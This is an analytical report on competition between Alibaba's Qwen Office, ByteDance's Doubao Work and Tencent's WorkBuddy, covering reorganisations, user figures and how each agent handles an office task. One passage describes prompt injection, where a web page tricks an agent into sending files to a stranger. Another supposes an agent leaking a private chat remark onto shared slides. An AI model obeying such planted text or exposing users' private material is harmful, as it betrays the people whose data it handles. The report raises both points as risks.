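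Shu Junliang argues that this product is needed because even a model that can take in a million tokens at once can't fit all the chats, documents, meeting notes and drawings from one project, so something has to find the relevant part first. In an interview in 郑玄's *阿里整合 AI 办公力量后，千问办公怎么打这场大战？* (2026), Shu said that the company should own this store of information and be able to use it with other suppliers' agents too.

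At the conference, Alibaba also launched the QwenNote A2, a 1,199 yuan device that turns speech into text and passes tasks to the agent, and a desktop robot called Eva. Shu said Alibaba made devices because they can capture conversations that never reach a computer. In October DoNews reported that nearly 100 people were working on an edition for online sellers, due before the Singles' Day sales on 11 November.

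Version 2.0 followed on 9 November. According to Alibaba, agents had made individuals faster, but projects still stalled while people waited for approvals, replies or handovers (凤凰网科技's *阿里发布千问办公2.0* (2026)). The new version therefore gives a team a shared space with a "digital employee" called Xiao Q. The team can link the space to several DingTalk groups, documents and spreadsheets, and Xiao Q can summarise progress or create and follow up tasks. Users can also set rules that start tasks automatically. For example, when a shop worker tags the area manager in a group and reports that an item is out of stock, Qwen Office can check the stock list and fill in a transfer request.

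Alibaba's example of the shared space is a team of five at the department store chain Intime, who used to collect coupon details from the chat groups of more than 60 shops and copy them into a spreadsheet. The groups and the spreadsheet are now linked, and the agent does the copying, according to 财经网's *千问办公2.0发布，首个支持多人与Agent协作的Team Agent来了* (2026). The article is company publicity and gives no figures for the time saved or the agent's error rate.

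The same publicity calls this the industry's first feature that lets several people work with an agent, which is doubtful because Tencent's business version of WorkBuddy had offered projects shared by staff and agents since June. Version 2.0 also lets users mark several passages in a document and have the AI correct them in the original file. If this works reliably, it fixes the kind of editing problem that Alibaba's staff reported with Wukong.

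The shared space depends heavily on DingTalk. DoNews' *千问办公2.0实测* found that a personal account could not use it, and that a team first had to put its background material into DingTalk. A team that normally talks in WeChat groups would have to move everything there before starting. The testers also got no response from Xiao Q until they tagged it by name.

### Did the competition start again?

On 27 August, less than a month after Qwen Office opened to the public, Ding Yu's team relaunched Qoder for general work. The welcome page now read "more than coding", and users could choose between "coding" and "general" modes. In general mode, Qoder can read local files, control a browser and other programs, and produce documents and spreadsheets. To free the name Qoder for the new program, the team had renamed the old desktop program Qoder IDE two weeks earlier, a change announced in Qoder's *IDE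 リリースノート* (2026).

钛媒体 concludes that Alibaba's products were competing with each other again. Alibaba had just described Qwen Office in its results as its flagship, unified productivity agent, but it now had another product for much the same jobs.

Alibaba does not seem to have published a direct comparison of Qoder and Qwen Office, so this one relies on how it describes each product. According to Qoder, coding is becoming a general ability, useful to anyone who wants to turn an idea into something that works. Alibaba presents Qwen Office as a one-stop AI productivity platform, and Shu emphasises what companies require from an agent, such as a clear identity, limits on the data it can see and a record of what it did. These descriptions suggest that Qoder is for people who want to make things, while Qwen Office is for organisations that want to run their work through agents.

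The distinction is weaker in practice. Ding's team had used nearly the same explanation in January for QoderWork, which is now the base of Qwen Office. Qoder has also expanded beyond individual users. On 23 September, the day after Qwen Office presented its collaboration feature in Hangzhou, another Alibaba team added a very similar feature to the new Qoder, projects where staff and agents can discuss plans together. According to the release notes from Qoder (2026), business customers can use these projects, along with teams of agents and scheduled tasks in the cloud.

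Still, some overlap is normal when a coding agent can already do most office tasks. Anthropic sells Claude Code alongside Cowork, and ByteDance kept a separate coding line when it moved the TRAE team into Doubao. Qwen Office also remains Alibaba's lead product. It has the Qwen brand, its own division and DingTalk's sales force, and Shu told reporters in September that Alibaba's office AI was "undoubtedly" converging on it.

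Two Alibaba products again compete for some of the same users, as 钛媒体 says, but "horse race" overstates it. In the spring, any of the three agents could have become Alibaba's main one. Nothing suggests that Qoder could now replace Qwen Office as the main agent. By October, Qwen Office had more monthly users than any other office agent, according to QuestMobile.

Customers who paid for QoderWork have the most reason to complain. In early September, some were still asking what would happen to their paid benefits, while Qoder's website still offered QoderWork for download as one of its own products. Accounts and usage allowances did not fully carry over between the products. In an earlier LatePost report cited by 钛媒体, one person familiar with Alibaba guessed that the merger would not be largely complete until the end of 2026.

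## Why did ByteDance launch Doubao Work in August, after its rivals?

ByteDance started early with office AI but was late to offer it as a single product. Feishu, its workplace platform, had offered an AI agent since the end of 2023, more than two years before Tencent opened WorkBuddy to the public. But ByteDance's agents came from separate parts of the company, and until 30 July 2026 the only person in charge of both Feishu and Doubao was the chief executive, Liang Rubo. ByteDance then put its office products under the head of Doubao and launched Doubao Work 26 days later.

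### The products ByteDance already had

Coze started in 2023 as a way to build chatbots without writing code, and its third version, released in 2026, is an AI platform for teamwork, according to Caijing's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026). Feishu's agent Aily dates from the end of 2023. TRAE followed in 2025 as a coding tool, and in June 2026 ByteDance turned part of it into TRAE Work. Doubao's own team came last, and on 24 June it began selling a professional subscription with a mode for office tasks. Feishu's product team was also helping to build an enterprise edition of Doubao that worked inside Feishu.

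One of these products, TRAE's original coding program, TRAE IDE, was fairly popular. *字节AI战略，变了* (黄青春, 2026) reports that it and QoderWork ranked just behind WorkBuddy in Analysys's count of visits for June. But TRAE IDE is for programmers, so its visits are weak evidence of demand for ByteDance's office software.

LatePost's *腾讯、阿里、字节的AI办公大战* (2026) gives the fullest account of why none of these products took the lead. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance's senior managers expected AI to disrupt search first. They concentrated on chatbots and spent little on TRAE, ByteDance's coding tool, because coding looked like a small market. They later changed their minds after seeing Claude Code's revenue, but Chinese programmers did not adopt AI coding tools on the same scale as Americans. By the end of the year, ByteDance was pursuing a mass audience again, and it outbid its rivals for the Spring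 Festival Gala.

Aily had a different problem, which was its price. Feishu's salespeople had easily sold AI meeting notes for a little over 10,000 yuan a year, but Aily cost from nearly 100,000 to nearly 300,000 yuan, and few customers bought it. Eventually the sales team told customers they would get no discount unless they bought AI.

This makes one of ByteDance's favourite statistics less impressive. More than 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products, according to DoNews' *字节跳动To B战略升级*. Both accounts can be true. "AI products" presumably includes the cheap meeting notes, and some buyers may just have wanted the discount, so the figure does not show that companies wanted an expensive agent.

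Doubao was cheap and very popular, but people thought of it as entertainment. LatePost reports that only a few hundred thousand people were paying for the professional version. In the first half of the year, more than 70% of Doubao's use came from making videos, while slides, documents and other office work made up about 15%. Doubao's team says these numbers are far from the real ones, but the article gives no other figures. One team member told LatePost that office work and business customers were now the most important direction, since even "the teacher", OpenAI, had turned that way.

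ByteDance's products also had different managers. Feishu was its own business unit, while TRAE and Coze belonged to an engineering department. Feishu and Volcano Engine had separate sales teams calling on the same companies.

Tencent had scattered teams too, so that can't be the whole explanation. The clearer difference is that Tencent decided in March to bet on office agents and gradually moved its resources to WorkBuddy. ByteDance's senior managers visited Anthropic and other American companies after the New Year campaigns and came back wanting to do more for business customers, but for months they left Doubao and Feishu to pursue this separately. In early July, Feishu's salespeople suddenly learned that they had to sell Doubao's enterprise edition as well.

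### The July and August reorganisation

On 30 July, ByteDance told all its staff by email that it was splitting Feishu in two. Feishu's product team joined Doubao's under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao, and Feishu's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Zhao. The people who sell, market and support Feishu joined a new unit in Volcano Engine, the Creativity Service Platform, under Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. Lin Chan, who runs Feishu's sales, and Shi Zhijun, who runs its strategy and marketing, report to Tan.

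This was a large demotion for Xie, who had been at ByteDance for 12 years and had spent ten of them building Feishu. Zhao had run Doubao only since September 2025, after jobs in advertising, user growth and personnel. Zhao reports to Zhu Jun, who heads AI and ranks below Liang, according to 潮涌AI's *终于，张一鸣迎来了「豆包办公」时刻* (2026). Xie therefore went from one level below the chief executive to three levels below. He admitted to his staff that the change had been rushed.

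Feishu's revenue growth was still speeding up in 2025, when DingTalk was already slipping. 黄青春 argues that Feishu's weakness was the kind of product it sold, because companies had bought it to help people work together and now wanted software that would do some of the work. Feishu's AI features also relied entirely on Doubao's models.

Liang gave his own reasons at a staff meeting on 6 August. He said AI for productive work had developed faster than the company expected, so business customers mattered more. He hoped Doubao would become a "trunk" business like Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), which brings customers to ByteDance's shopping and local services.

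Outside observers gave more weight to money and to competition from Tencent. In 刘媛媛's *巨头血战AI办公，谁掉队风险最大？* (2026), Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, described the companies' turn to office AI as defensive. In his view, ByteDance was putting a money-losing chatbot inside a tool whose customers were used to paying. 全天候科技's *办公级Agent三国杀一触即发* (2026) suggests that the growth of Tencent's WorkBuddy made it hard for other companies to keep waiting.

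All of these probably played a part, but pressure from rivals fits the summer timing better than the other reasons do. LatePost reports that Feishu had regarded WorkBuddy as one of its main threats since June, and that Alibaba moved to merge its three agents in early July. ByteDance could have acted on the other reasons in the spring, since Doubao had been expensive to run for months and Liang later dated the arrival of usable agents to the end of 2025.

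At first the reorganisation left out TRAE and Coze. On 31 July ByteDance was still running TRAE Work alongside Doubao's enterprise edition, and 全天候科技 expected the internal competition to continue. But on 24 August the technology news site 36Kr reported that the TRAE and Coze teams were moving into Doubao, with their product and operations staff reporting to Zhao (*字节AI 生产力整合*, 2026).

| Product | What ByteDance did with it | Source |
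|---|---|---|
| Feishu | Kept its existing products and services | DoNews |
| Aily's assistant in Feishu | Renamed it "Doubao Work partner" | 36Kr |
| Doubao enterprise edition | Turned its entry in Feishu into the entry for Doubao Work | Caijing |
| TRAE Work and Coze | Began combining their abilities with Doubao's for office work | 36Kr |
| TRAE's coding programs | Kept them as a coding line under the Doubao brand | 36Kr |

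ByteDance said the change would not affect existing users' rights. This did not commit the company to keeping TRAE Work and Coze as separate products, though people who had built agents on Coze had some reason to want that.

Doubao Work came out the next day, 25 August, in the earliest week that 36Kr had reported as possible. The TRAE and Coze teams therefore can't have contributed much to the first version as members of Doubao. Most of it seems to have existed already. Some Feishu customers were testing the enterprise edition by 30 July, and the Doubao team spent the week before the launch adding missing features. According to 奇点研究社's *“豆包工作”撕开入口，大厂AI办公的终局猜想* (2026), the team added phone control of users' computers on 17 August, a virtual desktop for Windows on the 18th, a cloud computer on the 19th and a side panel for work on the 20th. More than 200 skills and connectors to other software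 followed.

Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told 魏蔚 that the reorganisation helped ByteDance move this fast because fewer managers had to agree on each decision. He also credited ByteDance's earlier work and market pressure. This seems right, since ByteDance had most of the parts of an office agent by early summer, but Doubao's managers could not make decisions about Feishu until 30 July.

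### The launch offer

People could start using Doubao Work by downloading a separate desktop program, updating the Doubao program already on their computer, or updating Feishu and using the new button at the bottom of the window. Anyone who downloaded the program and logged in, or updated Doubao, got a free 30-day subscription, according to 龙玥 (2026), in *字节加入企业办公Agent大战*.

ByteDance did not announce what Doubao Work would cost afterwards, according to eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* (2026). That matters little to someone who wants help with one presentation, but it makes it harder for a manager to budget for a year of software, so the offer suited individuals better than companies.

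The three entry points also served somewhat different people. The button in Feishu was for staff whose employers were already ByteDance customers. The Doubao program was for people who knew the chatbot and might never have heard of Feishu. The separate program was for everyone else, including people who wanted an office agent without a chatbot. In July, 潮涌AI had described ByteDance's plan as building the agent into Feishu while Tencent and Alibaba made separate desktop programs. By the end of August, ByteDance offered both an agent inside Feishu and a separate desktop program.

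### Doubao's audience as an advantage

Arguments for ByteDance's chances usually start with how many people already use Doubao. In *AI办公，一场血腥堑壕战*, 风辞远 (2026) compares competition between office agents to trench warfare and describes Doubao as ByteDance's trench, from which the company can lead consumers into business use.

The audience is certainly large. QuestMobile counted 382.3 million monthly users for Doubao in June, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Qwen had 167.2 million, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek had 130 million, and Yuanbao had 49.8 million. Doubao had more users than the other three put together. (Xsignal's figure of 528 million for the same month also includes Doubao's website, which probably explains much of the difference.)

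A free user could become a paying one in small steps. Someone who asks Doubao questions on a phone already has an account and probably trusts the brand. They install Doubao on their work computer, where clicking "Work" at the top of the chat page switches it from chatbot to agent. The free month lets them try it on a few real tasks. If it saves them time, they may pay for a subscription themselves.

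The next step is to sell to their employer. If the company uses Feishu, the employee can log in with a Feishu account, and the agent can read the chats, documents, meeting notes and calendars that the employee is allowed to see. This should make the agent more useful, and once several colleagues depend on it, the company has a reason to pay for everyone. Tan Dai's sales team can then offer the company Feishu, if it isn't already a customer, or the models and computing to build its own agents. 黄青春 describes much the same plan, which starts with free chat, moves to personal subscriptions, and reaches companies through Feishu's customers.

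The early steps could save ByteDance a lot of money. *字节AI办公大重组* (董静, 2026) cites a press estimate that Tencent spent nearly 100 million yuan on outdoor advertising for WorkBuddy in four cities. ByteDance could reach many of the same people by adding a button to a program they already had. 风辞远 argues that the easier an agent is to open, the more people will try it at first.

But most of Doubao's 382.3 million users were unlikely to reach the button, because they mainly use phones and Doubao Work started as a desktop product. In June, AI apps had 499 million users and AI programs for computers had only 18 million, according to QuestMobile figures in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026). Even if all 18 million used Doubao, they would equal less than 5% of its app's audience. The rest had to install software first, as they would for WorkBuddy.

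Few of them seemed to be paying, either. Even if half a million people had bought Doubao's professional version, more than LatePost's description suggests, they would have been about 0.13% of June's monthly users. The true share may be higher, because Doubao's team disputes the numbers, and it had time to grow, because the subscription was less than six weeks old when LatePost published. But it would have to grow a great deal before the size of the audience mattered much to revenue.

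Critics of the traffic argument also point to the New Year campaigns. According to 风辞远, few consumers stayed afterwards and even fewer wanted to pay. The point about retention does not apply to Doubao, whose daily users fell least after the holiday, according to LatePost, but the point about payment does.

In a company, the person who likes a product is often not the one who buys it. An employee can recommend Doubao Work, but the IT department will ask who can read the files. eWeek notes that business customers want strong security, reliable permissions and links to the systems they already run.

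### Feishu and the case for a separate product

ByteDance explains Doubao Work much more by its connection to Feishu than by the chatbot's audience. On 15 September, Liang appeared for the first time at Feishu's annual conference, which was also a conference for Doubao Work. He said an agent, its model and the place where people work have to fit closely together. Doubao would supply the agent, Volcano Engine the models and computing, and Feishu the workplace. 龙玥 also calls the link with Feishu the main difference between Doubao Work and an ordinary agent.

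Liang had reason to praise Feishu that day, because he was speaking to its customers and people had been saying for weeks that ByteDance was pushing it aside. He recalled that ByteDance had worked on Feishu for more than two years before releasing it, the longest he had held back any product there. The conference title put Feishu before Doubao Work, which observers took as another reassurance. But in the reorganisation, Feishu's head had started reporting to Doubao's head, and the new product carried Doubao's name.

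An Alibaba employee asked LatePost whether the chatbots Doubao and Qwen need Feishu and DingTalk more than those workplace apps need the chatbots. For selling to companies, Doubao probably needs Feishu more. People may try an agent because they recognize its name, but the agent also needs work records that Feishu can supply, such as what a customer agreed to last week. Without Doubao, though, Feishu would have found it much harder to reach people whose employers use WeCom or DingTalk.

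There is also a case for keeping chat and work apart. LatePost argues that adding AI to an old product changes little, because its functions, staff and way of making money are already settled, so a company does better to build a new product for professional users. The argument was partly about workplace platforms like Feishu, but it applies to chatbots too. Someone making a funny video in Doubao wants something quick and forgiving, while someone asking an agent to change a budget needs to see which figures it changed and may want it to stop and ask first.

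A separate Doubao Work could also add office features faster, according to 36Kr. ByteDance compromised by creating a new program and brand for work, with a second way to open it inside the old chatbot. Alibaba similarly gave Qwen Office the chatbot's name but its own program and octopus mascot. Tencent kept WorkBuddy quite separate from its chatbot, Yuanbao.

The June figures suggest that a company does not need a large chatbot to have a popular office agent. Tencent had the smallest chatbot of the three companies but the most popular office agent, while ByteDance had the largest chatbot and no leading office agent. Reach may still matter, since Tencent also had WeChat, with 1.154 billion monthly users by QuestMobile's count (凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*, 2026). The figures show that people can discover an office agent through something other than a chatbot.

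Doubao's audience was therefore most useful for getting people to try Doubao Work, and ByteDance used it well by offering a free month. The product's more recent additions are for employers. On 3 December, TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) reported that companies could now create shared agents in Doubao Work, which are of little use to people who came from the chatbot and work alone.

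## How does each product carry out an office task?

All three agents work in much the same way. They differ more in where the work happens and in whose records they can read.

The following example is invented, but it uses only functions that ByteDance has announced or reviewers have tried. Meng is a sales manager at a company that sells coffee machines and uses Feishu. On a Friday afternoon, she asks Doubao Work for ten slides for Monday's meeting that cover October's sales and explain why the eastern region missed its target. Her material is a month of group chats, the notes from four meetings and a sales table.

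### Splitting the goal

The agent has to split Meng's one sentence into smaller jobs, such as finding October's discussions, adding up the table by region, looking for reasons and drafting an outline. ByteDance says Doubao Work splits the task itself and then calls the tools it needs, according to DoNews' *豆包工作正式发布* (2026).

A skill can supply part of the plan. In 智东西's *深度体验豆包工作48小时，我发现通用Agent搞不定的企业场景，它有了新解法* (2026), the tester asked for research on the AI office industry, then a document, then slides. Doubao Work read a built-in skill for industry research and drew up its own headings, from market size and profits to technology and government policy. It produced a Feishu document of about 25,000 Chinese characters with 47 sources. The tester had set the order of the three stages, so the agent did most of its own planning within the research stage.

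A bad plan affects every later step. If the agent takes "October's sales" to mean orders signed when the meeting is about machines delivered, all ten slides can be wrong even if they are neat and consistent. The agent could prevent this by asking first, and Doubao Work sometimes does. *实测豆包工作* (雷晶, 2026) reports that before making an advertising video, it checked the purpose, length and picture shape and offered a storyboard. But Meng can't count on it to ask whether she means orders or deliveries, so it is safer for her to specify.

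### Finding the company's records

Meng logs in with her Feishu account, so the agent can look for the chats and meeting notes itself. 郑施婧 (2026) argues in *豆包工作跳入AI办公“深水区”，是新插件还是新同事？* that this works better than the usual method of uploading files for the agent to search. The agent can't tell from an uploaded price list that a newer one has replaced it. In Feishu, the same list has a date, an author and a project attached, and the agent may also find the chat in which someone announced the new prices. With uploads, 郑施婧 says, people could spend half an hour collecting files and explaining who everyone was before the agent started work.

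This is a real advantage, but 郑施婧 goes too far in saying that it removes the main problem with uploaded files. The agent still has to search a large pile of records and pick out the few that matter. A date helps it choose between two price lists. It doesn't help if Meng's colleagues agreed on a discount over the phone, or if the agent simply misses something. (When 雷晶 asked for a table of recent articles with links to every draft, two of the links were missing.)

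The agent also has little background on a team that has just started using Feishu, because there are few old documents or meeting notes to read. If Meng wants to compare her prices with a competitor's website, the Feishu connection gives Doubao Work no particular advantage. In November, ByteDance added another source of background by letting users import past conversations and memory from products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, 凤凰网科技 reports. If Meng used to prepare her monthly report in ChatGPT, Doubao Work might learn her preferred layout from those conversations.

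Meng has to authorise the agent's access, and it then inherits her Feishu permissions. It can't open a salary file that she can't open, or approve an expense that she has no right to approve. ByteDance also says it keeps personal and company data apart, but didn't explain how in the launch announcement. The separation matters to people who also use Doubao at home, since few of them want their personal questions to appear in an employer's search.

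An agent that inherits a user's permissions also inherits any mistakes the company made in setting them. If someone left a file of staff bonuses open to the whole company, Meng would probably never come across it, but an agent searching for everything about the eastern region might.

A second weakness is that the agent uses Meng's permissions to make slides for other people. She may belong to a private chat among regional managers, and the agent may put a remark from it on slide six without telling her, where the whole department will see it on Monday. ByteDance advertises that finished work goes back into Feishu, where colleagues can edit and reuse it and the agent can draw on it for later tasks. That is useful for next month's report, but it could also spread the remark further. Meng needs to check where the material came from as well as whether it is right.

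### Choosing tools and using the computer

The agent should total the sales table by region using a spreadsheet program or a short piece of code, rather than write out the totals from memory. Doubao Work offers skills, connectors to other software and "work partners", which are agents for particular kinds of work. Users can also combine several agents into a team. In ByteDance's example, a data agent, a research agent and a design agent work together on a data report. One agent is probably enough for Meng's ten slides, and more agents would add handovers where something could go wrong.

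If a program has a connector, the agent can request data from it directly. But suppose Meng's delivery figures are in an old stock system without one. The agent then has to use the screen as a person would, looking at an image of the window, finding the right button and clicking it. 郑施婧 calls this the industry's main approach to operating a computer. It needs no help from the software's maker, but it is fragile. A job may require the agent to download an attachment, tidy it in Excel, log in to a company system, fill in a form and send the result to a manager, and a mistake at any step can ruin the rest.

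ByteDance says Doubao Work operates the browser and computer only after the user authorises it. On Windows it can work in a sandbox, a virtual desktop separate from the user's own. Meng can keep writing emails while the agent clicks through the stock system, without giving it control of her whole computer. According to 郑施婧, Meng can watch what the agent does, pause it, take over or go back a step.

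The sandbox protects Meng's computer better than it protects her company. If the agent places a wrong order in the stock system, the order is real, and going back a step on the virtual desktop may not cancel it. Pausing the agent helps only if Meng notices the mistake in time, and she gave it the job partly so that she wouldn't have to watch.

Some jobs also need files outside the sandbox. 雷晶 used a phone to have Doubao Work tidy the screenshots and videos on a computer's desktop. The agent listed the files and waited for confirmation before deleting any. Confirmation is the more important safeguard for a job like this, because the agent couldn't do the work if a sandbox blocked its access to the files.

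Using the browser also carries the risk that a web page will contain text written to trick the agent, for example into sending a file to a stranger. ByteDance's announcement lists safeguards covering devices, permissions, usage limits, encryption and the auditing of operations, but does not mention this kind of attack.

The audit is mainly useful after the task is done. If someone questions the figure for the eastern region on Monday, a log of the agent's operations should help an administrator see which table it opened and what it did next. The log can't show whether the agent interpreted the table correctly, so Meng would still have to compare the figure with the source.

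### Moving a long job to the cloud

Making ten slides should not take long enough to need a cloud computer. But suppose Meng also wants to know whether competitors change their prices over the weekend. The agent has to keep checking their websites until Sunday night, and Meng wants to shut her laptop before then. She can hand this part to a cloud computer, then follow its progress and add requests from her phone. 郑施婧 gives similar examples, such as collecting data for several hours or watching competitors for several days.

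Phone control lets Meng operate her own laptop and reach its files from her phone, so the laptop has to stay on. With the cloud computer, the work runs on a remote machine and doesn't need her laptop.

If the sales table exists only on Meng's laptop, someone has to copy it to a place the remote machine can reach, and that copy then sits on servers outside her company. 徐 and 周 point out that businesses want extra computing on demand but also want to keep sensitive data inside their own systems. Checking prices on public websites is an easy case, but sending a customer list to the cloud would need more thought and probably a conversation with the IT department.

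### Correcting one part

When 雷晶 asked for a marketing plan, Doubao Work delivered it as a Feishu document and a PowerPoint file, with a speaker's script. Colleagues can edit the Feishu document together, and the PowerPoint file opens in ordinary office software.

Suppose the chart on Meng's fourth slide compares October with September, but she wanted to compare October with the same month last year. She can draw a box around the chart and ask for the right comparison, and Doubao Work changes only that part. The feature works on documents, tables, slides and web pages, and ByteDance says it saves computing and time.

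The bigger benefit for Meng may be that the slides she has already checked stay the same. A language model rarely writes a presentation the same way twice, so if it rewrote the whole presentation, she would have to reread every slide.

A small correction is quick to make, but it can also leave the slides inconsistent, because numbers in a report tend to appear in more than one place. The new chart might show sales in the east down by 8%, while the summary on slide ten still gives 12%, the fall since September. Meng has to notice this and ask for both changes.

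### The certification announced at launch

ByteDance said in its launch announcement that Doubao Work was among the first office agents in China to pass two certifications, one for office-agent capability and one based on a cloud benchmark. 龙玥 repeats the claim in nearly the same words.

The names suggest that someone tested whether the product could do office work and how it performed in the cloud. The announcement doesn't say who ran the tests, which tasks they used, what counted as a pass, how Doubao Work scored or whether the tests covered the Windows sandbox.

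Without those details, the certification is weak evidence for someone choosing a product. It does not show how often Doubao Work would get Meng's figures right, or whether its permission controls would stop a determined attacker. Doubao Work was only "among the first" to pass, so other products may also have passed, and the certification is no reason to prefer it to WorkBuddy or Qwen Office. A company would learn more by testing all three agents on last month's report and checking the results against the answers it already has.

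### The same job in WorkBuddy and Qwen Office

Meng would have more reason to choose WorkBuddy if her company used WeCom, and more reason to choose Qwen Office if it used DingTalk. 徐 and 周 report QuestMobile's view that all three products can take a job, carry it out and report back, and that they differ mainly in which machine does the work and where the result appears.

| | Doubao Work | WorkBuddy | Qwen Office | Source |
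|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work runs | The user's computer or a cloud computer | Mainly the user's computer; the business version also has cloud agents | The user's computer or the cloud | 徐 and 周; IT168 |
| Control from a phone | Operate the computer remotely; follow cloud jobs | Watch the computer's desktop live and take over | Start and follow tasks in DingTalk or the product's own phone version | 徐 and 周; 郑施婧 |
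| Moving between devices | A cloud job continues after the computer shuts down | A phone takes over a task on the computer | Tasks, conversations and files stay in step on phone, computer and web | 徐 and 周 |

WorkBuddy's focus on the desktop suits Meng if the sales table is an Excel file on her laptop, because she doesn't have to move it first. The agent opens files and runs programs on the laptop, but the language model normally runs on remote servers, so the parts of the table that the model reads still leave the computer.

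On the train home, Meng can view her office computer through WorkBuddy on her phone. If the agent has opened September's table by mistake, she can take over and open the right one. But a job running on her computer stops if the computer is turned off. To leave it running over the weekend, she would need to keep the computer on or use one of the cloud agents in the business version.

WorkBuddy is also good for small corrections, because Tencent Docs sits in a side panel next to the conversation. *实测腾讯WorkBuddy* (魏琳华, 2026) describes selecting some cells in a spreadsheet and asking for a bar chart, which appeared in the right place. Previously, a user had to leave the conversation and open the file in another program. 魏琳华 notes that Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work already had similar functions.

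The journalist 骁云 tested Qwen Office with nearly the same inputs as Meng's report. 骁云 gave it five days of a product team's chat, about 400 messages, and asked for a weekly report. Qwen Office produced a web page with each day's conclusions, a list of tasks with names attached and a separate column for disagreements, including one about a data format. It also turned a meeting into notes that separated decisions from unfinished business.

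骁云 uploaded a 500-row sales file and asked for totals by region, the top three salespeople and a bar chart. 骁云 reports that Qwen Office returned the totals and names, but made a pie chart instead of a bar chart. The mistake is easy to fix, but someone in a hurry might miss it, especially when the numbers look fine.

Qwen Office 2.0 goes furthest in moving work between devices. Meng could start the report on her phone after visiting a customer, continue on her laptop and check it in a web browser, with the same conversation and files in each place. This is more convenient than WorkBuddy's remote control if she changes devices often, but remote control is better if the job needs a program installed only on her office computer.

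The agents can also take actions that affect other people. In 骁云's trial, Qwen Office checked three people's calendars, created a meeting and sent the invitations. When asked to remind a colleague about a customer's question, it sent an alert through DingTalk. 骁云 does not mention a separate confirmation before either action. 徐 and 周 write that Qwen Office's shared spaces record changes to files and can restore an earlier version. However, restoring a file won't recall an alert that a colleague has already read.

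### Which models do the work?

The three products began with different policies on language models, but by November all of them offered models from other companies.

| Product | The company's own models | Outside models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy, August | Hy3 | GLM, MiniMax, Kimi, DeepSeek | 龙玥 |
| Qwen Office, August | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, added on 14 August | 骁云; 龙玥 |
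| Doubao Work, at launch | Doubao 2.1 Pro and 2.1 Turbo | None | 雷晶; 郑施婧 |
| Doubao Work, from 12 November | Doubao 2.1 Pro and 2.1 Lite | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and others | 凤凰网科技 |

WorkBuddy offers a wide choice of models, so if one keeps misreading Meng's sales table, she can try another without changing products. But few sales managers know whether Kimi or GLM is better at finding the reason for a bad month, and trying both takes time. The automatic setting helps by letting Tencent choose the model, though Meng then gives up control over which one she uses.

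龙玥 cites the view that companies used to compete over whose model was strongest, but now want people to bring real work to their product, whichever model does it. The next problem is deciding which model should do each job. The best model may be slow or expensive, and a difference of a few cents per task adds up when a company runs many tasks.

Alibaba has added outside models to Qwen Office, but users can't necessarily choose them. In *一次模型测评后，我开始重新理解WorkBuddy*, 徐婷 (2026) describes being unable to pick one by hand in the desktop program in October, nearly two months after they were added. According to Qwen Office, its settings decided which model to use, and the models available depended on the account, the version and where the user opened it. This is simpler for Meng, who may not care what wrote her slides as long as they are right. But if they are wrong, she can't easily find out whether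 another model would have done better. The company's own model has also changed since the launch. 钛媒体's *千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？* reported a switch to Qwen4 on 12 November.

徐婷 also came across a reason not to judge an agent by its model alone. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash model did badly on a research report and a small game in an ordinary chat page. It did much better on both inside WorkBuddy, where it could search the web, edit files and test its own work. There it corrected many of the wrong figures and finished the game, which had been stuck. Some of the improvement may be luck, since this was a second attempt at two tasks, but being able to open the sales table and check a total is an obvious advantage.

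ByteDance launched the product with only its own models, which kept it simple and meant there was only one set of models to tune, but gave Meng less choice. In September, 郑施婧 criticised the policy for making the product less flexible and keeping users from picking the best model for each task. ByteDance probably had the technical ability to include other companies' models, because its own TRAE Work already offered GLM, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. It may have wanted its new flagship to promote Doubao's models, or it may have had too much else to finish in August.

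Doubao Work added the third-party models Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek on 29 October, starting with business customers. The models were on by default, and companies did not have to buy them separately, according to *豆包工作开放企业第三方模型调用能力，首批接入 Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek，调用按用量扣减 AI 点数* (李, 2026). Administrators can switch them on or off individually or by supplier, and set different rules for phones and computers. They can also limit a model to particular staff, departments or groups, according to *豆包工作接入Kimi、GLM和DeepSeek模型，不同模型按倍率消耗额度* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

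Everyone else got the outside models on 12 November, with labels showing how quickly each one uses up a subscription's allowance. 爱范儿's *刚刚，豆包工作官宣接入 Kimi、DeepSeek，AI 模型自由来了* (2026) suggests choosing a model based on the difficulty of the task and the model's ability and cost. Meng could use a cheaper model to sort a month of chats and a stronger one to explain the missed target. But if the cheaper model overlooks the message about a delayed shipment, the stronger one may never receive it.

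An IT department might also want to know where the outside models run. A request to GLM could stay on ByteDance's servers or go to GLM's developer, and neither 李 nor 凤凰网科技 says which. A company that has approved ByteDance as a supplier may not have approved the other models' developers. Since the models are on by default, its administrator has to check the settings before staff start using them.

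## How do the three companies' strategies for reaching businesses differ?

ByteDance starts from the knowledge its customers keep in Feishu. Alibaba starts from the procedures that organisations already run in DingTalk, and from its cloud customers. Tencent starts from individuals who install WorkBuddy themselves, and from the contacts in WeChat and WeCom. The three strategies have become more similar since the summer. By November, each company had put an agent inside its workplace platform and offered teams some way to share one.

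### What a workplace platform gives an agent

An agent that helps one person mostly needs that person's files. Shu Junliang says in 郑玄's interview that when an agent works for a whole company, someone has to know who brought it in, which data it may open and who answers for its mistakes. He adds that a company's agent has to run in the cloud because it can't stop working when an employee goes home.

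A workplace platform already holds information an office agent can use, including a list of staff with their departments and managers, rules about who may see what, and often years of chats and documents. It is also on employees' phones. 徐 and 周 describe chat software moving into the background, where it supplies records and permissions, while the agent becomes the part people use. Qwen Office is available in DingTalk's group chats and side panel, and Doubao Work is in Feishu's phone app. WorkBuddy uses side panels and small built-in apps in WeCom and WeChat.

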